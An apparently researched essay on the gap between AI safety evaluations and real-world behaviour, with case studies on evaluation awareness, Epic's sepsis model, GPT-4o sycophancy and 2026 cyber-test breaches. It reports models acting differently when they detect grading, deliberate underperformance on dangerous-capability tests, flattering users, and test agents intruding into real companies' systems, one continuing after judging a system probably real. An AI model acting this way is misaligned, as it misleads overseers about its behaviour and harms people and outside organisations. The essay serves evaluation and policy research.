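The production figure is surprisingly high. A comment on the forum post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* cites much lower rates of reasoning about tests or scoring in ordinary traffic, about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies, though the commenter thinks these are undercounts. The rates most likely differ because the November study selected moments when an agent had just encountered a warning, and such moments resemble a test. The two counts probably also used different methods.

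Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to models often guessing wrongly what the test was about. The success rate was 46.1% overall, 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and only 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Presumably the models in this last group took the warning for one of the planted instructions and ignored it, which would have been correct in a prompt injection test.

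These percentages alone don't prove that the guess caused the failure. When the model reads the warning closely, it may be more likely both to identify the objective and to respect the warning. So in some runs the researchers told the agent only that it was in an evaluation, which produced no significant change. In others they named an objective, and success rose substantially when they named the correct one and fell substantially when they named a wrong one. Close reading can't explain that result, because the researchers chose which objective to name.

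The formula suggests that awareness alone was an unlikely explanation. Judging by the models' statements, *a* − *b* was at most 83.7 − 4.6 = 79.1 percentage points for any model. For awareness alone to produce the largest gap, 37.4 points, a model's success rate would have had to fall by at least 47 points when it took the situation for a test. An effect that large should have been visible in the intervention.

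However, a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. In most evaluation cases, the models already stated that they were in a test, so telling them often gave them no new information. If the announcement changed the model's assessment in only 30% of runs, a real effect of 20 points would be measured as 6 points. The finding that awareness itself changed little is therefore weaker evidence than the finding about objectives.

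The intervention also took place inside the evaluation, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses. Developers build safety tests to provoke known failures, and the warnings in this one may have been harder to interpret than those that real programmers write. A harder test would lower the scores even of a model that never recognised it as a test. The largest gaps did appear in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, which supports the paper's explanation, but six models is a small sample for such a pattern.

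The test still helped to rank models, since OpenAI reports that those with better scores in the evaluation tended to do better in production too. But a pass mark also requires test scores to be close to performance in production. If a model respects warnings in 80% of real cases but only 55% of test cases, a standard that requires 70% would reject it even though it meets the requirement in use.

OpenAI studied its own models using its own test and records, and it decided which cases were comparable. It has some interest in concluding that poor test results overstate how badly its models behave for customers. But it also published evidence that one of its safety tests was off by up to 37 points, which could hurt its reputation. Outsiders cannot repeat the production half of the study without access to OpenAI's records.

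Outside researchers have found something similar in Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides the model's remarks about testing into those that describe a test of ability and those that describe a test of safety. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its remarks were about ability than when they were about safety. A safety test could therefore overstate or understate the model's safety, depending on which kind of test the model infers. This is an association in one model, but it is consistent with the results of OpenAI's intervention.

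### How far the comparison with emissions software goes

Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it, which raises the question of whether AI models also behave well only when they detect an evaluation.

The comparison holds for validity, because a test is poor evidence of how a product behaves in use if the product behaves differently when tested. AI researchers change the cues in a prompt to detect such differences, and German officials varied the laboratory cycle for the same reason.

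The analogy with Volkswagen doesn't extend to intent, because people at Volkswagen wrote software to recognise the test, while evaluation awareness in AI models seems to arise from ordinary training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study metagaming, which is roughly reasoning about how a task will be scored or supervised instead of about the task itself. They don't consider it harmful in itself, and a passage quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes it as "a broad category of convergently useful reasoning".

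Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models aren't gaming tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. In the same article, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. The two statements are compatible, because a test can lose its validity without any person or model planning it.

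A developer could still come closer to Volkswagen's position if it knew that its model behaved much better in tests than in use and gave a regulator only the test results. How the gap arose would then be a poor excuse. Regulators may not need to prove intent anyway. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against temperature-dependent diesel software that didn't have to detect a laboratory test. A standard for AI could likewise limit the gap between behaviour in tests and in use, whatever caused it.

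The direction of the gap differs too. Volkswagen's cars were cleaner in the test, while OpenAI's six models did worse in it. But other studies of AI models found the opposite:

| Study | Comparison | Behaviour in a test, or after a cue about one |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025 | Researchers added or removed remarks about testing | Better: fewer covert actions |
| peralice, Fable 5.2 | One added line about a benchmark | Better: fewer shortcuts |
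| Hsu and Arnesen, six models | Safety test against real use | Worse: more warnings ignored |
| Anthropic, "Hacker Opus" | Researchers announced that they would grade the task | Worse: more harmful behaviour |

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. On safety tests that had nothing to do with grading, the resulting model behaved no worse than the normal one. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave by announcing that they would grade the task and making the grader clearly visible. It had apparently learned bad habits that it applied only to graded work.

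An assessor can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves better in tests than in production. What a low score means also depends on the test, and in a test of dangerous skills, such as hacking, a low score is reassuring. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says that Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers the possibility that a model temporarily lowers its performance on such tests, either because a person told it to or of its own accord. Such a model could pass the test and be more dangerous in production than its score suggests, just as a car can pass a laboratory emissions test and pollute more on the road.

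### Making tests more like use

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the subject, recommends making tests more realistic, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing awareness directly. Suppression means altering a model's internal activity so that it no longer detects the test. This is useful in research, but the altered model isn't quite the product that customers will use. A model can also behave differently depending on whether it infers that its ability or its safety is being tested, so suppressing both inferences together might introduce a new error.

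A test task needs a realistic purpose as well as a realistic appearance. The study of unstated awareness concludes that the plausibility of the task matters more than how realistic the scenario looks. Even when a model doesn't suspect that it is being tested, the result can mislead. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that convincingly passes a test of designing a company's security systems, but is then deployed in a setting that the test didn't represent.

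Developers can get realistic tasks by taking them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI start with anonymised conversations that people had with an earlier model. They keep all the earlier messages and have the new model write the next reply. They use the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies as a forecast of its rate after release.

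OpenAI researchers tested whether simulation could predict how models misbehave in real use, using four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before they could see any data from real use, so they could not adjust them to fit the outcome. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed a lot between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%. Predictions based on deliberately difficult test prompts were correct in 7 of 13, about the same as chance. With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the simulation is wide, from about 64% to nearly 100%, but even its lower end is better than chance.

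The models also had trouble telling the simulated conversations from real ones. When asked, a model identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9 to 100% of the time, but it labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones.

The chat version of this method is still a static test, because no user reacts to the new model's reply. It shows how much more realistic better inputs can make a static test, but not what would happen if the reply led the user to change the course of the conversation.

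For agents, OpenAI lets the new model carry on with the whole task. A second AI model imitates the tools' replies, using a snapshot of the original files and the recorded session. This is a dynamic test, but an inconsistent reply from an imitated tool can reveal that the setting is artificial, which OpenAI acknowledges may change the model's behaviour.

Even this much data cannot rule out very rare failures. By the 3/*n* rule, 1.3 million conversations without a particular failure would show only that it happens in fewer than about one in 430,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have more than 200 such failures daily. Developers can add tests based on past failures. OpenAI says that better results on such tests led to safer behaviour in production, but it gives no figures.

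### What an outside assessor would need

Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between evaluation and production directly. This is probably the most useful remedy, because it measures the combined error from all causes, including unidentified ones. It would serve the same purpose as fuel meters in European cars, but AI developers keep their records private.

Developers have a good reason not to share records of production use, which contain private conversations. OpenAI points out that developers usually can't share these records with academics or safety organisations, so the most informative evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it. Removing names doesn't always protect privacy, because a programmer's session may contain a client's code, and a long conversation about someone's illness can still identify that person.

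An assessor wouldn't need to read very much. To estimate a gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, when success rates are near 50%, the number of cases needed on each side is about

(1.96 / 0.05)² × 0.5 ≈ 770

So 770 test runs and 770 production decisions would be enough, if the cases are independent. Finding the production decisions is harder than running the tests, because if one session in 1,000 contains a relevant warning, somebody has to search about 770,000 sessions. The developer could run the search and show the assessor only the matches, but then it could also leave out unfavorable ones. It would be fairer for the assessor to supply the search program, draw a random sample of the matches, read those cases on the developer's premises and take away only the counts.

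Comparing a model's behavior under evaluation and in production takes time and cooperation, and outside evaluators often get little of either. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows indicates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products, so the arrangement improves evaluators' access more than it secures their independence.

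Even with full access, an assessor who must certify a model before release has no production record for it. The assessor could run a simulation on an earlier model's conversations, or correct the new model's test score by the gap between the earlier model's results in testing and in production. OpenAI's results suggest this correction would be unreliable, because the gaps for its six models differed by as much as 27 percentage points on the same test.

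## Failures found in use, and the risks of testing under real conditions

Developers' checks have missed serious problems in AI products that later reached the public. Two cases are unusually well documented: a hospital warning system whose weakness took about three years to discover, and a chatbot update that its developer withdrew within days.

### A warning system that followed the doctors

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed and validated the model on records of more than 400,000 patient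 encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 76 to 83%. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so random guessing would give 50%.

Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the University of Michigan's hospitals, found that nobody independent had validated the model. He and his colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and in June 2021 they reported an area under the curve of 63%. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of those 843 stays, so about one alert in 38 concerned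 a patient with sepsis who had not been treated in time.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation of the difference. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used clinical criteria instead and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

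The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, and the patient's score jumps at 2:15. In old records this can look like a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings. It told Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies of the model's performance. These are fair points. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. The patients, the definition and the timing all differed in the 2021 comparison, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

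A later study at the same hospitals isolated the timing. Researchers took the scores that the model had already given to 77,000 adults in ordinary care and changed only which scores they counted. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

| Scores counted | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Throughout the hospital stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
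| Only before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Hospitals buy a warning system to learn of a problem before their doctors suspect it, and at that stage the model was barely better than chance. But a test on complete hospital records would have given it an excellent score of 87%. Testing on more records, or at more hospitals, would not have revealed the mistake.

Epic released a new version in 2022, built differently and using the international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so it's unclear how much the criticism influenced the change.

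The new version of Epic's model does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The area under the curve was between 82 and 92%, close to Epic's own figures of 83 to 86%. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the area was still 80 to 90%.

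Even so, a hospital couldn't just install the new version and trust it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff at the University of Michigan would have to respond to every score above 14 out of 100, while staff at Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait for a score of 37. At those thresholds, 74 to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients.

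More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, its area under the curve ranged from 65% at one site to 84% at another. It may therefore work tolerably well for some of those organisations, but they would have to check.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was released despite these faults.

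The company had run fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users but also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Its own experts had spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, it had also given the new version to a small number of real users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

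The new version did well on the fixed tests, and users in the trial liked it, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results rather than the experts' impression. It had no release test for sycophancy, the term researchers use for this kind of flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that users were already commenting on the excessive praise by the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could expose many people to the fault.

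The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Static testing was not to blame, since the test was about as realistic as a test can be, with real people using the real product for their own purposes. OpenAI had also just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it rewards during training, and it thinks this probably contributed to the problem. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. Goodhart's law applies directly here, because training had pushed the model towards the quantity that the test would measure.

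After the withdrawal OpenAI announced several changes to its checks:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the process that every update goes through before release.
- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release, even on the strength of qualitative impressions and when the A/B results look good.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
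- Interactive testing by experts would count for more in the final decision.

The sycophancy test is useful, but it covers a hazard that is now well known. Volunteers may notice new hazards, though people who sign up to try unfinished software aren't typical users. The most interesting change lets an impression block a release. The judges who rejected the crash-test dummy in 1972 would not have accepted "it felt slightly off" as an objective result, and two groups of experts might disagree about it. But in this case that impression was the only check that correctly indicated a problem. A company can use such evidence on its own products more easily than a regulator, who may have to defend a refusal in court.

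The two failures came to light at such different speeds mainly because of who could see them. Anyone can recognise absurd praise, and thousands of people can post examples of it on the same day. A nurse who receives no alert has nothing to notice, and if the patient turns out to have sepsis, staff may put the delay down to sepsis being hard to spot. Singh's team needed access to tens of thousands of records to see the pattern. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most consequential failures of deployed AI are often quiet in this way, because they look like ordinary work. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common such failures are, though they would be hard to count in any case.

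### Monitoring medical devices after approval

Somebody therefore has to look for quiet failures, which is the purpose of post-market monitoring. Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require it for high-risk systems, and makers of automated cars already have to report on cars in service. But it has been used longest for medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates in the United States.

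FDA's rules were originally written for products that stay the same. A maker that significantly changed an approved device had to apply again, which suits a hip implant better than a program retrained every few months. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can instead submit a plan of future changes with its application. Once FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

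The plan has to describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis device might plan to retrain it every six months on each hospital's own records. The plan could allow a retrained version to replace the old one only if it reached an area under the curve of at least 80% on the most recent patients. If the maker later wanted to use the device on newborn babies, it would have to apply again, because the plan wouldn't cover that use.

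This is a sensible compromise, but its value depends on the test in the plan. If the maker of this device counted scores from the whole hospital stay, as in the first row of the Michigan results, successive versions could pass at 87% without giving a useful warning.

FDA, which has decades of experience with medical devices, has also begun to ask how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. On 30 September 2025 it published a request for comments on practical ways to do this, following an advisory committee meeting in November 2024. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real World Evaluation of AI Enabled* (2025) says that the request covers how to detect, assess and mitigate changes in performance over time. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* says that it is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance.

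The sepsis model shows why the question is difficult. Hospitals have different patients, and this alone changes how useful an alert is. In the study by Wong and colleagues, between 2.2 and 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis, depending on the site. Suppose that a model catches 60% of cases everywhere and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Where 7.1% of patients have sepsis, the share of alerts that are correct is

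(0.071 × 0.6) / (0.071 × 0.6 + 0.929 × 0.1) ≈ 31%

Where 2.2% have it, the same calculation gives 12%. If a hospital took over a neighbouring clinic with healthier patients, its alerts could become much less reliable even though the software had not changed.

Staff reactions to the alerts also change the data. Suppose 100 patients are on their way to sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. If quick treatment stops 20 of those 60 from ever meeting the criteria, the records will contain 80 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 40. Its measured success rate falls from 60% to 50% because its alerts helped prevent 20 cases. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Researchers often define sepsis partly by whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues looked for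 signs of this by comparing the rate of sepsis before and after the new version was introduced, and found no significant change.

A hospital can avoid the problem by running a model silently for a while, so that it calculates scores but nobody sees them. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. A hospital that doesn't yet have a warning system could easily run such a test, and would learn how well the scores predict sepsis among its own patients, but not how its staff would respond to the alerts.

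### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

Regulators also collect reports of harm. Manufacturers of medical devices must normally tell FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. These reports are valuable because a single one can prove that a hazard exists. They can't show how often it occurs, because

failure rate = reports / (number of uses × share of failures reported)

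and a report contains neither of the numbers under the line.

Comparing how often two tools fail requires knowing how often each is used and what share of its failures staff report. Suppose hospitals send in 40 reports about tool A, which doctors have used four million times, and ten about tool B, which they have used 100,000 times. A has more reports in total, but B has 100 per million uses and A has only ten. If staff report half of B's failures but only one in 50 of A's, the true rates are 200 failures per million uses for B and 500 for A, so A fails more often.

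Trends in the number of reports are just as misleading. If reports about chatbots double in a year while use triples, the rate of problems per use has fallen by a third, assuming that people are as likely to report a problem as before. They may not be, since a famous case encourages others to report theirs.

It isn't obvious what counts as one use of an AI system. A chatbot's developer could count messages, conversations or people, and a harmful influence might build up over months of conversations that each look harmless. The developer at least has the logs, while outsiders usually have to rely on the press. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, files an article about Epic's model (*Report 3012*) under a single incident, although the Michigan team had counted 1,709 missed cases at one university's hospitals.

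Regulators could partly solve this by requiring developers to report the amount of use along with the incidents. Aviation authorities similarly relate accidents to the number of flights. Regulators could also have experts check a random sample of uses to estimate the share of failures that go unreported. A few thousand sampled cases would give a better estimate of the failure rate than any number of voluntary reports, unless the failure is very rare.

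### When a test reaches real organisations

Testing a product in realistic conditions before release should leave fewer problems to find afterwards. But realistic tests can also hurt people, as several did in 2026.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found intrusions at three organisations, the earliest in April. In the tests, Claude models had to find hidden information in simulated networks and were told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that helped to run the tests.

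Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, describes who was affected:

| Affected | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| A company with the same name as the fictional target | In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | The model continued after concluding that the system was probably real |
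| A security company, among others | Software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems, and the model got into the security company's infrastructure | A public software registry removed the software after about an hour |
| A company with an application on the internet | An internal research model broke into the application | The model stopped after concluding that the system was real and had nothing to do with the exercise |

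Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest intrusion had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the organisations had not detected anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The records that revealed the intrusions had been available all along, but nobody had searched them for signs of intrusion.

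Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, since the models had false information about where they were. This seems right for the third model, which stopped when the evidence changed. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which in some cases reasoned that the real company must still be part of the exercise. Here a model did real damage because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave too well when it recognises one.

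Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate could understate the risk if few of the runs had an open route to the internet. If only 1,000 did, the rate among them would be 0.6%, about 140 times as high.

Some of the danger came from details that make a test convincing. The fictional company had a plausible name, and a real company had the same one. Testers could avoid this by using internet addresses permanently reserved for examples, which no company can own. But a capable model would probably recognise such an address, which would make the test less useful for predicting the model's behaviour in use. Strict isolation has a similar drawback, because models in real use often have internet access.

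In most tests, the people who bear the risk have agreed to it or at least know about it. A volunteer in a drug trial signs a form, and a company that wants to test its own defences can hire somebody to attack them. The three organisations in Anthropic's case had not agreed to any risk. Anthropic promised closer monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on its partners' infrastructure. Monitoring during the run would help most, since reading a transcript three months later is too late to prevent harm.

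### Harm before release

These incidents bear on an older objection to treating AI as a matter of product safety. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, describes a common kind of proposal in which a developer builds a system and may release it if it passes an evaluation. He thinks this fails for advanced AI because nobody can yet evaluate such a system reliably, and because a dangerous system could do its harm before anyone releases it.

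He supports the first reason with several examples of systems that passed a test without having the property it was meant to check. In one, a programmer evolved small programs to classify pictures, and they did surprisingly well. The pictures came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the programs had learned to tell them apart by how long each picture took to arrive. In another, simulated organisms evolved to recognise the researcher's test environment and slowed their reproduction while they were in it.

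Epic's model had a similar fault, since its predictions reflected the doctors' suspicions as well as the patients' symptoms. But such faults are a reason to improve tests and keep checking after release, as product regulators already do. They are a reason to abandon the product-safety approach only if a single undetected failure could be catastrophic, leaving no chance to correct it. Korzekwa thinks the stakes are that high, and readers who disagree will find his first reason much weaker.

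His second reason looks stronger after 2026. One of the three models in Anthropic's incidents was a research model that the company never intended to release, so a conformity test before sale would never have applied to it. The EU AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not trials in real-world conditions. Korzekwa's main fear, however, is of AI that seeks influence outside its intended domain, and Anthropic says none of its models tried to escape or pursued goals of their own. Its incidents were more like a laboratory accident than an escape. OpenAI's models got onto the internet by exploiting a flaw, which is closer to what he described.

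Korzekwa says he is not an expert on product regulation, offers no alternative, and accepts that rules like those for products may be a useful part of a wider policy.

Other industries already regulate harm that can occur before a product is sold. A drug company must apply to the FDA before first giving a new drug to people, and it normally starts with a few dozen volunteers. Microsoft's series of studies on what AI testing can learn from other fields includes a less encouraging one on computer security. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker writes that people began to worry about computer security in the 1960s, when several users first shared one machine. Many experts expected to solve the problem by setting standards and testing systems against them. Sixty years later, he writes, this approach is still the closest thing to an answer, but "at best a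 partial success".

Computer security is probably a better guide to advanced AI than dresser safety, because attackers adapt to whatever the standard requires. Baker's verdict partly supports Korzekwa, since decades of standards and tests have not made computers secure. But partial success is still worth having, and no one has found a better answer in sixty years, so governments probably should not wait for one before setting any rules.

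Staged release is the usual compromise between testing everything beforehand and learning from harm afterwards. A developer gives the product to a small group first, watches what happens, then widens access. Suppose a new chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. If 500 million people receive it at once, it harms 50,000 of them. If 1,000 people try it first, the chance that it harms any of them is only about 10%, so the developer will probably notice nothing. With a second group of 100,000, the developer should expect about ten cases and can stop the release before it reaches everyone else.

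The calculation assumes that somebody recognises those ten cases. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group, and the trial made the company more confident in a bad product. Staging also works best when a developer can withdraw the product. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in a day because it runs the model on its own computers, but a developer that has let anyone download its model can't recall the copies.

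Staged release also does not protect anyone from tests that take place before the first stage. Regulators would have to cover those tests by setting requirements for the developer's own laboratory, as they do for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. One simple requirement could be that a technician checks before each run whether the test machine can reach the internet. This static test takes little effort, can be repeated, and would probably have revealed the open connection in April.
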